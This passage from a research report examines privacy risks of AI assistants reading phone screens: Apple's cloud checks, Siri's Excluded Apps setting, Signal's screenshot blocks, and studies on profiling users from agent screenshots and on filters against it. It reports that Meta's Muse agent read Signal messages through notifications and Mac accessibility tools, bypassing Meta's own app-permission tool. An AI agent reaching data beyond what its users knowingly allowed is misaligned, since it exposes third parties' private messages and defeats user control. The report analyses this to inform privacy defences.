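These servers run the AI models on NVIDIA's graphics chips and use Intel's processors to keep the software in a protected virtual machine. They also use Google's Titan security chip, which InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) calls the anchor for the "root of trust", the component whose signature the other checks rely on.

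Apple added several protections because the machines are outside its own data centers. It keeps a permanent, public-style ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the system to make it harder to slip in a tampered one. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software check relies on at least two roots of trust from independent companies. The servers also restart shared software frequently and keep their encryption keys in a separate virtual machine that takes no outside input.

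Reports disagree about whether Siri AI requests run on Google's machines. Apple's announcement doesn't mention Siri AI, but in it Apple assigns "agentic tool-use and complex reasoning" to Google Cloud. In agentic tool use, a model chooses and operates other software to complete a task, as Siri AI does when it works across apps. Apple also says that Siri AI uses Apple's new models on Private Cloud Compute. Probably, some Siri AI requests run on Google Cloud and others run on the phone or Apple's own servers. Apple doesn't say what share goes to each, and users can't tell which machine handled a request.

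A Siri AI request on Google's hardware is still different from a Gemini chat. Apple controls the software and says the data can't be accessed by Apple "or anyone else", so Google's rules on chat history and human review shouldn't apply. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* reports that Apple executives have distinguished the arrangement from the systems behind Google's consumer AI.

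### What the checks prove

A valid certificate is good evidence that a server is running the software Apple published, but it doesn't show that the software is free of mistakes.

Meta built a comparable system so that WhatsApp could offer AI features such as message summaries. The security company Trail of Bits audited it before launch and found several flaws that broke its privacy protections, all of which Meta then fixed. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that the secure hardware behind such systems isn't a "silver bullet", because attackers can exploit any input that the system fails to measure or check. The audit doesn't show that Apple made the same mistakes, but it shows why outsiders need to inspect each system, even one from a company with plenty of money and security engineers.

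Outsiders have had longer to inspect Apple's original servers than the ones at Google. The accounting firm Ernst & Young reported on Apple's controls for setting up Private Cloud Compute, but Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers a period that ended on 30 April, before Apple announced the extension to Google Cloud. In June, Apple said it would phase in its full protections there over the summer. It also promised to publish all the software, give researchers access to live servers and update its security guide later in the year. Scientific American argued at the time that until Apple allowed this inspection, people largely had to take the company's word that the arrangement was secure.

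Users also have to trust the hardware. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that secure chips separate the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it. Apple did both jobs on its original servers. On Google Cloud, Google runs the machines and several companies help secure them. More companies could therefore make a mistake, but one dishonest or hacked supplier shouldn't be enough to expose the data.

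Whittaker's objection that confidential clouds still let companies decide how much privacy people get applies here too. Apple's announcement supports her on one point, because it promises that "Apple retains complete control over PCC software". Apple offers this as reassurance that Google can't alter the software, but it also means that Apple can alter it and change what iPhones send. Users and researchers might notice such a change, but they couldn't veto it.

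The objection is weaker if it means that Apple could easily read requests today, because doing so secretly would require Apple to defeat a check it built partly to guard against itself. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg is more doubtful about such checks. Writing about Meta's system, he argues that confidential computing has "shaky foundations" when the attacker is as powerful as the company running it. He recommends that anyone who wants AI in their chats run it on their own device.

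*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) describes the assumption behind secure messaging as being that a conversation is private to the people in it. Sending the conversation to even a well-protected server departs from that assumption. Ana would have to rely on Apple's server, and she may not own an iPhone or know that the server is involved.

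### Dictating a WhatsApp message to Siri

Before Siri AI existed, researchers found that Siri sent the text of dictated WhatsApp messages to Apple's servers. EFF reports that this was consistent with Apple's privacy policy, under which Apple also received details such as the recipient's phone number. As with messages written by Gemini, the assistant's provider received the text before WhatsApp encrypted it.

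Apple replied that this was expected behaviour for an app that uses SiriKit, the software that connects other companies' apps to Siri. It said it didn't store the transcript unless the user had opted in to help improve Siri. WhatsApp referred questions about the data to Apple.

Apple explained in its reply how the text reached its servers, but it didn't address what users would reasonably expect. Someone dictating a WhatsApp message sees WhatsApp's name, never the term "SiriKit", and knows that WhatsApp messages are encrypted. Incoming messages were better protected, because Apple said that the phone itself processed requests to read them aloud and didn't send their contents to its servers.

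At the time, Siri couldn't use Private Cloud Compute. It now can if the owner enables Siri AI, so a dictated message may get stronger protection than before, though Apple's current privacy page doesn't discuss WhatsApp specifically. With the older Siri, according to the page, the phone processes requests itself "whenever possible" and Apple's servers process the rest. Siri AI may therefore be safer for dictating a message, even though it has much deeper access to the phone. People who want to use neither can type the message in WhatsApp.

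### From scattered switches to Excluded Apps

EFF used the WhatsApp case to argue that users should be able to block the operating system's AI from a particular app, even if that meant losing some features. The setting would work much as phones already let people decide which apps can use their location. EFF made this one of the demands of its Encrypt It Already campaign in 2026.

Siri AI launched without such a setting. *Siri's Access To Your Personal Data Is Greater Than Ever* (Adorno, 2026) describes how owners had to open the App Access menu, choose an app and turn off "Learn from this App". A separate switch controlled whether the app's content appeared in search. None of these switches stopped onscreen awareness. An owner who turned them all off for Signal could still open Siri over a Signal chat and ask about it.

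App developers couldn't refuse onscreen awareness either, according to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2*. Apple had presented the feature differently two years earlier. MacRumors' *Apple Preparing for Upcoming Siri Onscreen Awareness Feature* (2024) described a tool that let developers make their apps' onscreen content available to Siri, which suggested that they would have a choice.

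Apple added Excluded Apps in iOS 27.2 on 26 October 2026.

| Version | How an owner could limit Siri's access | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Before iOS 27 | Turn off Apple Intelligence completely, or stop Siri from sending messages through a particular app | Apple Intelligence had no setting for individual apps |
| iOS 27 | Turn off several switches for each app | Onscreen awareness, unless the owner turned off Siri AI |
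| iOS 27.2 | Add the app to one list | Any app the owner hasn't added |

According to Apple's privacy page, adding an app to the list stops Siri from taking actions in it, learning from the information it provides, and using its data for suggestions in other apps. EFF found that doing so also stops onscreen awareness. If the owner excludes Messages, for example, Siri AI can no longer read or answer their texts. EFF regards these lost features as a sign that the setting works.

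The Excluded Apps list is simpler than Google's controls and covers on-screen content, which Google's app-by-app choices for Gemini don't. But it is an opt-out, so once the owner enables Siri AI, it can use any app the owner hasn't excluded. EFF has argued that built-in AI should never reach encrypted conversations without the user's opt-in consent. Excluded Apps doesn't meet that standard unless enabling Siri AI counts as consent for every chat on the phone. Signal has since added its own block, which is on by default, according to *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents* (Klosowski, 2026).

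The same update, iOS 27.2, also gave Siri AI more to read: photos attached in Messages, the people invited to calendar events, voicemails, and web pages the owner has visited or saved in Safari, according to Apple's release notes. Siri AI can also recall its past conversations, such as one in which it recommended a restaurant, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27.2 Features* (2026).

Someone who enabled Siri AI in September agreed to an assistant that used fewer sources of data than it did by November. Much of the data from the new sources also comes from other people. A voicemail is mostly the caller's words, and a calendar invitation may show who is attending a support group. Owners can exclude more apps, but only if they know about the new sources, and each exclusion makes Siri AI less useful.

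Excluding an app may not exclude copies of its content. If the owner pastes Ana's message into Notes, Siri AI can presumably still read the note even if the messaging app is excluded. If the owner asked Siri about the message before excluding the app, Siri's answers could also contain its content. Apple doesn't explain what happens to those answers.

The setting also works only on the owner's phone. In a group chat, one person can exclude the app while another asks Siri AI to summarise the same messages on the screen. The first person cannot prevent this from their own settings, and the chat shows no sign that it has happened.

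## Signal's block on screen-reading assistants

Apple's Excluded Apps list leaves each iPhone owner to decide whether Siri AI can read a chat, but Signal blocks assistants within its messaging app. It blocked Microsoft Recall in 2025 and began blocking the assistants built into iPhones and Android phones in November 2026. These blocks stop all screenshots, including ones the user wants to take, because Signal has found no simpler way to block an assistant.

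### Copy protection against Recall

When Recall returned in 2025, it skipped private browser windows, but Microsoft gave developers of other apps no similar setting. Signal instead used a Windows copy-protection feature that lets video apps mark their windows to keep films out of screenshots. According to Microsoft's documentation, Recall can't capture marked windows either. In *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall*, jlund (2025) announced on 21 May that Signal's Windows app would mark its window this way.

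Signal's Screen security setting is on by default on Windows 11. To turn it off, users must confirm their choice after a warning that Windows may then capture their chats. jlund called the method a trick that apps shouldn't need, and expected AI agents with wide permissions to be a more sophisticated threat than Recall.

### A different method for each system

Whittaker announced the phone blocks on 20 November 2026. On iOS 27, Signal blocks screenshots throughout the app by default, through a new setting called Block Siri AI. *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), by the anoni.net community, adds that the block covers the thumbnail an iPhone shows when its owner switches between apps. In *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages*, Pogorelec (2026) took an ordinary screenshot inside Signal, and it showed only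 the app's logo on a white background. This did not test whether the block works against Siri AI.

When Signal on Android detects an assistant asking to read the screen, it turns on Screen security, presumably by marking its window as secure, and shows a prompt that lets the user turn the setting off again. Signal didn't turn it on for everyone by default because many phone makers' versions of Android don't reliably notify an app when someone tries to take a screenshot, so the screenshot would fail without Signal being able to explain why. Users can also turn on Screen security themselves beforehand.

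Signal does not block screen-reading assistants on the Mac. According to the anoni.net article, macOS can protect an app from continuous screen recording, but Signal found no reliable way to stop single screenshots, which most agents use.

| System | How Signal keeps assistants out | When the protection is on |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Marks its window as copy-protected | By default |
| iPhone with iOS 27 | Stops screenshots in the app | By default |
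| Android | Turns on Screen security | After Signal detects an assistant, or earlier if the user chooses |
| Mac | No block; Signal advises owners to add it to Excluded Apps | Only if the owner does so |

### Signal's argument

Whittaker calls the built-in assistants "an existential threat to Signal". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Signal can promise privacy only while the apps in a conversation control who gets to read the messages.
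2. The operating system now captures messages after Signal has decrypted them, and makes them available to an assistant that may store them or send them to a server.
3. Signal therefore can't keep its promise by itself any longer.

Signal has never been able to hide messages from the operating system, which draws them on the display, so a hacked phone could always copy them. Outside experts have examined Signal's code and encryption for over a decade, but even perfect code can't prevent this.

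The operating system's maker now captures the screen on purpose. Previously, if software on a phone was copying someone's Signal chats, something had gone wrong, and Apple or Google had every reason to fix it. Apple, for example, fixed a flaw that caused iPhones to keep the text of notifications for deleted Signal messages. Nobody will fix an assistant for reading the screen, because it is designed to do that. Spyware also has to get onto each phone, whereas a system update installs an assistant on millions of them.

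The second premise is weaker for phones than it was for Recall. Recall took pictures every few seconds, but Siri AI and Gemini mostly look at the screen after the owner has called on them. Whittaker writes that the assistants "scan" the screen, which sounds like more constant surveillance than that. If you ask Siri about a Signal message, you have chosen to share that message, though you may not have chosen to share the rest of the screen. Gemini's screen context can also read the display without the owner tapping "Ask about screen", although as of 29 November it did so only in English.

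Signal's conclusion is right, then, but it was always partly true. Signal now can't reasonably assume that the maker of the phone's software isn't trying to read the messages. The block doesn't fully restore Signal's independence, because it works only if the operating system obeys it. The Doubao phone's assistant held a permission that could have overridden the same kind of protection. About the only penalty Signal can impose is to stop supporting a platform, which jlund wrote it would have to do if the platform was no longer suitable for private apps.

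### A default that covers the other people in the chat

Signal's developers added Block Siri AI to the iPhone app's code on 2 November 2026, a week after Excluded Apps gave owners a way to exclude Signal themselves.

Signal's block is on by default, so it also protects people who have never heard of onscreen awareness and wouldn't look for a setting to block it. Klosowski welcomed the fact that Signal's users only have to update the app.

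The difference grows with the size of the chat, because one unprotected phone can expose everyone's messages. If each member of a ten-person group independently has a 90 percent chance of having excluded Signal, the chance that all ten have done so is only about 35 percent. In most real groups, the odds would be lower because the setting was only weeks old.

Unlike Excluded Apps, Signal's default therefore protects Ana's messages on her friend's iPhone even if neither of them has thought about Siri. If she writes to her friend about her father's illness, the friend's iPhone keeps the message out of Siri's screenshots.

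But Ana can't stop her friend from turning the block off, which Signal warns may expose contacts' messages as well as the user's own. Signal could in principle tell Ana when a friend has turned it off, but that would reveal something about the friend, who might have done it because of poor eyesight. Keeping the block on by default and letting the phone's owner change it seems a fair compromise. It respects the owner's right to get help with their own phone, and it exposes Ana's messages only if somebody chooses to turn the block off.

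It makes sense to use both iPhone settings because they block different things. Signal's block stops screenshots by Siri AI and other software, while Excluded Apps stops Siri AI from using data that an app supplies in other ways.

### What the block costs and what it misses

People take screenshots of chats for good reasons, such as saving an address or keeping evidence of a threat. Levytam (2026) reports in *Signal Blocks iPhone Screenshots by Default to Keep Siri AI Out* that iPhone users can pause the block for 10 minutes. This is sensible because someone who turns off a protection to save one picture can easily forget to turn it back on. That could happen on Android, where Signal won't show its prompt again for 90 days after a user turns the setting off.

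jlund acknowledged a more serious cost on Windows, where screen readers and magnifiers may not work properly with Screen security on. People who depend on them may have to choose between reading their messages comfortably and keeping them out of Recall. Android screen readers should have less trouble, because secure windows stay open to accessibility services, including any that an assistant uses.

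Signal concedes that its remedy is incomplete. An assistant might get messages from files on the device instead of the screen. On Android, Signal can protect a chat automatically only if it detects the assistant. It also can't protect messages on another group member's Mac.

Notifications are another gap, because stopping screenshots inside Signal does nothing about an assistant that has notification access.

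### Meta's Muse

Assistants that people install themselves can use these gaps too. Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026, had more than 10 million downloads by mid-November. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report, draws on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour. One employee said Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she wrote. A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones.

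The AI could have made up a reminder like that. Meta said many of the messages its employees complained about were hallucinations, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the bank balances Muse sent to one employee were real. So Reuters tested the Signal claim directly, with help from Signal's staff and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society.

When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone, it got the text from notifications. On a Mac, it combined screenshots with Apple's accessibility tools for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed Connector, Meta's own tool for choosing which apps Muse may use. Constantin (2026) adds in *‘An extreme privacy violation’* that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

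Signal's new block probably wouldn't have stopped either successful attempt, since it doesn't cover notifications on Android and doesn't exist on the Mac. The iPhone result came out two days before Signal announced its block, so Apple's own restrictions on installed apps may well be why that attempt failed. Signal's blocks mainly defend against assistants that capture the screen.

Meta called the cases isolated incidents and said that Muse can enter other apps only through permissions people explicitly grant. This may be technically accurate, because the testers found that Muse used permissions from its initial setup. But a person who gives an assistant access to notifications during setup may be thinking of delivery updates, not a sister's encrypted messages. Connector makes the misunderstanding more likely, because people who see a list of connected apps may assume that Muse can't read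 the others. The sister gave no permission, but her message still reached an agent made by a competitor of Signal.

The Reuters tests support Whittaker's complaint about accessibility settings on the Mac, but on Android, Muse used notification access instead. An accessibility service would let an Android assistant see more than notification access does, and an app can't easily block these services without also shutting out the disabled people who rely on them.

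OpenAI may also be developing a screen-reading feature. According to unconfirmed reports, its ChatGPT app for Android contains unreleased code for reading the screen. Even if the reports are right, OpenAI may not plan to launch the feature, since companies often drop features they have started to build.

Apple has begun to restrict outside agents on the Mac. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) quotes Apple's October notice about Full Disk Access, a permission intended for programs such as backup tools. Apple said some developers were using it in ways that exposed people's files, mail and messages without their full understanding. The notice followed columnist Jason Aten's complaint that Muse had read the Messages database on his Mac. Meta said this required both Full Disk Access and a separate connection to Messages. Aten said he had declined that connection but later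 found it turned on. Heer found the story confusing, partly because Aten hadn't clearly described the circumstances.

In November, Apple gave macOS 27.3 app-by-app permissions for AI agents and stronger warnings about Full Disk Access (Pandey, 2026, *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access*). Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) reports that Apple said an update had restricted the accessibility route. Both changes leave the decision to the Mac's owner. Neither report describes a way for Signal to refuse agents on behalf of its users.

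### Signal's two requests

Whittaker asks Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers an easy, documented way to opt their apps out of AI access. The opt-out would cover the screen, files, notifications and programming interfaces, without making the app worse for its users. She also asks the companies for better documentation of how the assistants get data and what they do with it.

None of the three companies immediately responded to Starks, according to *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting in response to ‘existential threat’* (2026). The anoni.net article reports that Google and Microsoft declined to comment to another news site, The Record. Google and Apple seem more responsive in private, since Whittaker says that both are talking to Signal and that she is "cautiously optimistic".

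Signal currently has to stop people from taking screenshots in order to stop assistants from taking them. An opt-out that applied only to AI would let users take screenshots again. It could also close the notification gap, which Signal can't do today without removing the previews that many people want.

But every other developer would get the same power, including companies such as Taobao that may have commercial reasons to keep assistants out. One solution is to let developers set the default and let the phone's owner override it, as Signal already does with its own block. Taobao's customers could then let the assistant in, while Signal chats would stay blocked unless the owner chose to allow access.

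An opt-out would also need to bind outside agents such as Muse, or people could lose Siri's help with a chat while an installed app kept reading it. Signal would still be relying on Apple, Google and Microsoft to honour the opt-out, which is why its second request, for better documentation, matters. Without it, Signal's developers would have to repeat their months of forensic work to find out whether the opt-out worked.

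## What models can extract from an assistant's screenshots

Signal keeps its chats out of an assistant's screenshots, but most apps don't. When an assistant automates an app, it often sends its screenshots to a company's servers, where another AI model could search them for details about the user that the task never needed. Cen and colleagues used PriMobiBench, a benchmark they released in September 2026, to measure how much such a model could learn. They also tested whether blurring private details before the upload would help.

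### Fifty invented users

The observer in this test can see the screenshots but can't influence the assistant. The observer could be the company that runs the model, or someone else who gets hold of its logs.

Cen and colleagues invented 50 users, each with 25 attributes in five groups: identifiers (such as name and phone number), social attributes (such as occupation), behaviour and preferences, health, and finances. They sampled a few core attributes for each user and had a language model fill in the rest to match them.

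An assistant then carried out everyday tasks in 16 Android apps. In Uber Eats, for example, it searched for a nearby store, chose the one with the highest rating and ordered its top dish. This produced 320 runs, 20 for each app, averaging 11.4 screenshots each. The team planted 2,960 private details in the screenshots, about nine per run. They entered most of these through the phone itself, for example by filling in a form before the assistant took its screenshot, and used an image model to add the other 32 percent to finished screenshots.

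The team compared painted details with details entered through the phone, in case the painted ones were unusually easy or hard to spot. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini recognised 82.9 percent of the details entered through the phone and 81.7 percent of the painted ones. It recognised 81.2 percent on unedited Android screenshots and 78.6 percent on iPhone screenshots. The editing therefore doesn't seem to explain the results.

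### Reading a detail and building a profile

For recognition, each model had to list the private information in each screenshot, such as a name on a profile page. It then had to combine what it had found across the run into a profile of the user.

Some attributes in the profile appear as text on the screen, but the model has to infer others, such as an occupation from past food deliveries to a hospital.

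| Model | Details recognised | Profile attributes correct | Stated attributes correct | Inferred attributes correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.5% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.5V | 70.7% | 60.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 75.4% | 56.2% | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 65.2% | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 43.8% | 40.1% | 58.9% | 25.9% |

The profile scores come from step-by-step prompting, in which the model explains how each piece of evidence bears on the profile before filling it in. GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher, at 71.2 percent, with iterative prompting, in which it revised the profile over several rounds. It scored only 41.7 percent when asked to describe the user without a list of attributes to fill in. An observer who knows which attributes to look for can therefore learn much more.

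The models differ most in what they can infer. Qwen2.5VL-72B was almost as good as GPT-5-mini on stated attributes but 22 percentage points behind on inferred ones. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so newer and larger models can probably infer more.

The scores in the recognition column are uncertain because Cen and colleagues report two sets and don't explain the difference. GPT-5-mini scores 74.7 percent in their discussion of recognition by model, but 82.5 percent in the abstract and the results for the defence. The higher figure is probably right, since it matches the average of GPT-5-mini's scores on entered and painted details, weighted by the number of each. The lower set also gives GLM-4.5V an impossible overall score of 63.4 percent, which is below its scores on both stated details (79.7 percent) and inferred ones (63.9 percent). The profile scores are consistent throughout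 the paper.

### Which attributes are easiest to get

GPT-5-mini was best at extracting names, genders, phone numbers and email addresses, with success rates of 87 to 93 percent. Its success rates for payment cards and income level were 82 to 88 percent. The best models got only 62 to 67 percent of social attributes right, and most models scored below 50 percent on behaviour and preferences.

Models identified some health attributes 73 to 90 percent of the time when the screen contained a clear sign, but 20 to 54 percent of the time when it contained only hints.

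The models did well with contact lists, profile pages and app icons, and worse with photo thumbnails, advertisements and the status bar. The icons matter because an app can hide its contents from screenshots, but its icon still appears on the home screen. GPT-5-mini used icons as evidence of people's interests, among other things.

### Many tasks by the same person

Each run covers one task in one app, but a provider may receive screenshots from hundreds of one person's tasks. When Cen and colleagues combined runs from several apps, every model filled in more of the profile.

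The study also followed each invented user through four tasks, changing about three habits or preferences between one task and the next. GPT-5-mini got 68.3 percent of the changed values right, so an observer could keep a profile fairly up to date.

In another test, which provides weaker evidence, Cen and colleagues had each model build a profile five times from the same run, with its earlier answers still available. Qwen2.5VL-7B improved from 33.7 to 52.3 percent. The model saw no new screenshots, so the improvement came from going over the same evidence again, although Cen and colleagues interpret it as an effect of repeated interactions.

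### Limits of the test

Real people are less predictable than the invented users. The language model filled in the profiles so that they would be coherent, for example by matching income to occupation, which may have made the attributes easier to guess. On the other hand, the team discarded runs in which the assistant failed, and a real assistant that opens the wrong page may expose more than the task would suggest.

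GPT-5-mini also judged all the answers, including its own. This is less of a concern because it only had to check whether each answer matched the correct value, and human reviewers agreed with it in 98.5 percent of 400 cases. But it marked missing and wrong answers the same way, so the scores don't show how often a model made something up. This matters because a false guess, such as that someone has a chronic illness, could also harm them.

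PriMobiBench's biggest limit is that it measures only what an observer could do with an assistant's screenshots. Cen and colleagues offer no evidence that any provider uses them to build profiles of its users.

### Blurring what the task doesn't need

The defence that Cen and colleagues tested is meant to work before a screenshot leaves the phone. A fairly small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, divides the screenshot into elements such as buttons, pictures and text, and judges whether each is sensitive and whether the assistant needs it for the task. The system blurs the elements that are both sensitive and unneeded. During a dinner order, it should blur a message from the user's sister but leave the delivery address visible.

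The team compared this with two simpler versions. The ranges below cover five models building profiles and four assistants choosing actions.

| What the filter hides | Reduction in correct profile attributes | Reduction in correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive areas, without first dividing the screen into elements | 17–26% | 27–34% |
| Every sensitive element | 35–58% | 15–20% |
| Only sensitive elements that the task doesn't need | 31–47% | 6–10% |

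In their abstract, Cen and colleagues report a cut in profiling of up to 58 percent and a performance loss of about 8 percent, but no version of the filter achieved both. Profiling fell by 58 percent when the filter hid every sensitive element from Qwen2.5VL-7B, the weakest model. Hiding only unneeded elements caused the 8 percent performance loss and reduced profiling by at most 47 percent.

Suppose a dinner order contains evidence of ten attributes. The screen states four (the user's name, phone number, address and payment card), and the observer has to infer the other six (occupation, interests, lifestyle, spending patterns, shopping preferences and fitness habits). At GPT-5-mini's average success rates, the observer would get 4 × 0.833 = 3.3 of the stated attributes and 6 × 0.591 = 3.5 of the inferred ones, or about seven in total. If the phone blurs only what the task doesn't need, GPT-5-mini's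 overall success rate falls from 69.5 to 47.2 percent, and the observer would still get about five of the ten.

The loss to the user may also be larger than 6 to 10 percent, because that is the loss per action and a task takes many actions. For an assistant called AutoGLM-Phone-9B, the share of correct actions fell from 94.3 to 88.4 percent. If a task needs 11 correct actions in a row and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing it falls from 52 to 26 percent. Assistants can often recover from a mistake, so the real loss should be smaller, but Cen and colleagues didn't measure how many tasks the assistants completed.

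The filter is also much too slow for a phone. On a powerful desktop graphics card, it took 19.7 seconds per screenshot, or almost four minutes for an average run.

### What 16 people noticed

Cen and colleagues also showed 16 people two series of screenshots, each from a different invented user. One series was ordinary and the other was blurred by the gentler filter. Participants rated how much they agreed that the screenshots might expose each type of private information.

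Thirteen of the 16 agreed that the ordinary screenshots carried a privacy risk overall, and five agreed that the blurred ones did. The average rating fell from 3.70 to 2.78 on a five-point scale. This suggests that blurring may reassure people more than it should, since in the main test GPT-5-mini still got about two thirds as many attributes right with the same filter as without it.

People were also worse at spotting clues than facts. The models had correctly inferred 32 percent of the attributes that participants rated as unlikely to be exposed or weren't sure about. Occupation and interests were typical examples. Counting "not sure" as a mistake is a little harsh, and the study was small. But the participants were looking specifically for privacy risks, and someone using an assistant for an everyday task probably wouldn't be.

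### Hiding first, then revealing

A phone could instead start by hiding whatever is likely to be private and reveal only what the task needs. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a filter in *CAPED*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a beach photo to Bob, and the assistant may also capture the chats listed near Bob's and every other photo in the gallery.

CAPED works in four steps:

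1. A small local model reads the request and lists which apps and items it involves, here Bob and the beach photo. This happens before anything leaves the phone, because the request may itself be private.
2. For each screenshot, CAPED checks what kind of screen it is. It leaves settings visible, hides pictures in galleries and file lists, and hides both pictures and text in messages, contacts and health apps.
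3. It reveals items that match the request. For a photo, a local model checks whether the picture really shows a beach.
4. It replaces names with placeholders in both the request and the screenshot. The remote model can then tell that the two refer to the same person without learning that he is called Bob.

To test this, Shen and colleagues planted private facts in 28 tasks and had a model look for them in the screenshots that CAPED would have sent. They counted only facts that the task didn't need, and gave more weight to serious ones, such as health or legal problems. They measured leaks only in runs where the assistant finished the task, so a filter couldn't score well by hiding so much that the assistant got stuck.

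Without protection, 76.6 percent of the weighted private facts leaked. The CAPED filter reduced this to 26.8 percent. The assistant completed 25 of the 28 tasks with the filter and 24 without it.

A simpler filter that replaced only sensitive text barely helped, with 75.2 percent still leaking, because photos and shopping recommendations also reveal a lot. ByteDance has promised to mask identifying details in some Doubao requests, but this may protect less than it seems to if the masking covers only text.

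Another version of CAPED hid everything that might be private, regardless of the request. It cut the leaks to 2.8 percent, but the assistant completed only nine tasks.

Leakage fell less in real apps, from 43.3 to 34.7 percent in nine tasks using Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. These apps display private material close to the item the user wants, so revealing one email can easily reveal parts of others.

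CAPED also reveals more of the app when a request is vague. If the user asks for "my latest receipt", the phone can't determine in advance which item to reveal. In successful runs with broad requests like this, 61.4 percent of the weighted facts leaked, compared with 19.1 percent in other successful runs.

### Finding the private details

Both filters depend on software that can recognise what is on the screen. Wang and colleagues tested this ability separately in GUIGuard-Bench. Human reviewers marked the private items in screenshots from real assistant runs, and eight models then tried to find the same items.

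On Android, the models correctly judged whether a screenshot contained anything private 89.0 percent of the time, on average. But they found only 52.9 percent of the individual private items. They found just 8.8 percent and also correctly labeled the type of information, how risky it was and whether the task needed it. On PC screens, the models found only 13.5 percent of the private items.

The test counted an item as found only if a model matched both its text and its position, so a blur in roughly the right place could have hidden some items counted as missed. But the eight models included large cloud models such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a model small enough to run on a phone would probably do worse.

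Private items are much easier to hide than to find. When Wang and colleagues put black boxes over the items that people had marked, two strong models could recover only 2 to 7 percent. Most of these were details that the human reviewers had missed and so left uncovered. Replacing private text with invented text of the same length was less effective, and the models recovered 13 to 19 percent.

### Could a phone do this before uploading?

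Shen and colleagues caution against comparing their CAPED results directly with those from GUIGuard-Bench. CAPED's score measures what leaks over a whole task, while GUIGuard-Bench checks individual items on the screen. The two are still useful together because they test different parts of the problem.

| | Shen and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 28 tasks with planted facts, and 116 ordinary Android tasks | 241 recorded runs on Android and PCs |
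| Who decides what is private | Rules for each kind of screen, plus local models | Human reviewers; models then try to match them |
| Main privacy result | Leakage fell from 76.6% to 26.8% | Models found 52.9% of private items on Android |
| Cost to the assistant | Completed tasks fell from 66.4% to 55.2% | With black boxes, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correct taps fell from 97.9% to 77.5% |
| Tested on a physical phone | No | No |

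CAPED's completion rates in the table come from AndroidWorld, the set of 116 ordinary tasks. Shen and colleagues examined the 19 tasks that the assistant completed without CAPED but failed with it. CAPED rarely hid a button the assistant needed. More often, the assistant took a different path because the screenshots were altered, or ran out of steps. Some failures were unrelated to CAPED.

These results probably understate how much filtering every app would hurt the assistant's performance. In about 45 percent of the steps in the AndroidWorld test, CAPED didn't recognise the kind of screen and treated it as public. A screenshot of someone's diary app could therefore go to the cloud unfiltered. Hiding unfamiliar screens by default would be safer, but the assistant would presumably fail more often.

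Wang and colleagues suggest letting the remote model plan from a masked screenshot while a local model finds the button on the original. This would avoid much of the loss in correct taps, but the remote model would still have to plan well with parts of the screen missing, which some models could do. Plans made from masked Android screenshots were scored from 0 to 4 on how closely they matched the same model's plans from unmasked ones, and Wang and colleagues consider a 3 acceptable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.98, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built to operate screens, scored 0.65. In a live trial of the whole system, the assistant completed substantially fewer tasks with masking, even when the filter left visible the information the assistant needed.

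Speed is a more manageable problem. CAPED added about 2.3 seconds to each step and 5.7 seconds at the start of a task, much less than the filter from Cen and colleagues added. But it ran on test computers and a server, and nobody has yet measured its speed or battery use on a phone.

Filtering before upload therefore looks like a feasible way to send less data, but it does not yet appear to guarantee that private details stay on the phone. It would help most with specific requests in familiar apps.

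### When the private detail is the task

Even a perfect filter has to leave visible whatever the assistant needs for its task. If the user asks the assistant to move Friday's therapy session, the remote model has to be able to identify that calendar entry. The assistant also can't answer Ana's message about her father's hospital appointment if the filter hides the message.

In the runs from Cen and colleagues, about 19.7 percent of the private information was sensitive and needed for the task, while 24.8 percent was sensitive but not needed. They don't explain how they classified the rest.

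Placeholders help a little. CAPED could hide Ana's name, but the screenshot sent to the remote model would still show that someone close to the user has a father in hospital. Other screenshots might identify her, because CAPED processes each one separately and doesn't track what earlier ones revealed. Weekly requests to move or confirm therapy sessions would also reveal a pattern, even if each request sent only the data it needed.

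The phone could at least ask the user before revealing private information to the assistant. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *PrivWeb*, an add-on for assistants that use a web browser. A local model hides less sensitive details by default, and for highly sensitive ones it pauses the assistant until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". It detected private information with an average accuracy of 75.4 percent, so its decisions about when to ask would sometimes be wrong. CAPED can also ask before revealing a hidden item, but Shen and colleagues haven't tested this with users.

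A prompt lets the user refuse, but if they choose "Allow", the detail goes to the remote model. Ana gets no prompt. For requests like these, her privacy depends on where the model runs and what data its operator keeps.

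## What people understand when they give permission

A permission prompt shown before an assistant reveals a private detail helps only if the person reading it knows what "Allow" will lead to. Phone prompts usually name a resource, such as the calendar, and leave out what a model could conclude from it. Informed consent requires that people understand roughly what they are agreeing to and can refuse without losing something they need. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that for many phone users neither condition holds.

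### Five statements about each phone's owner

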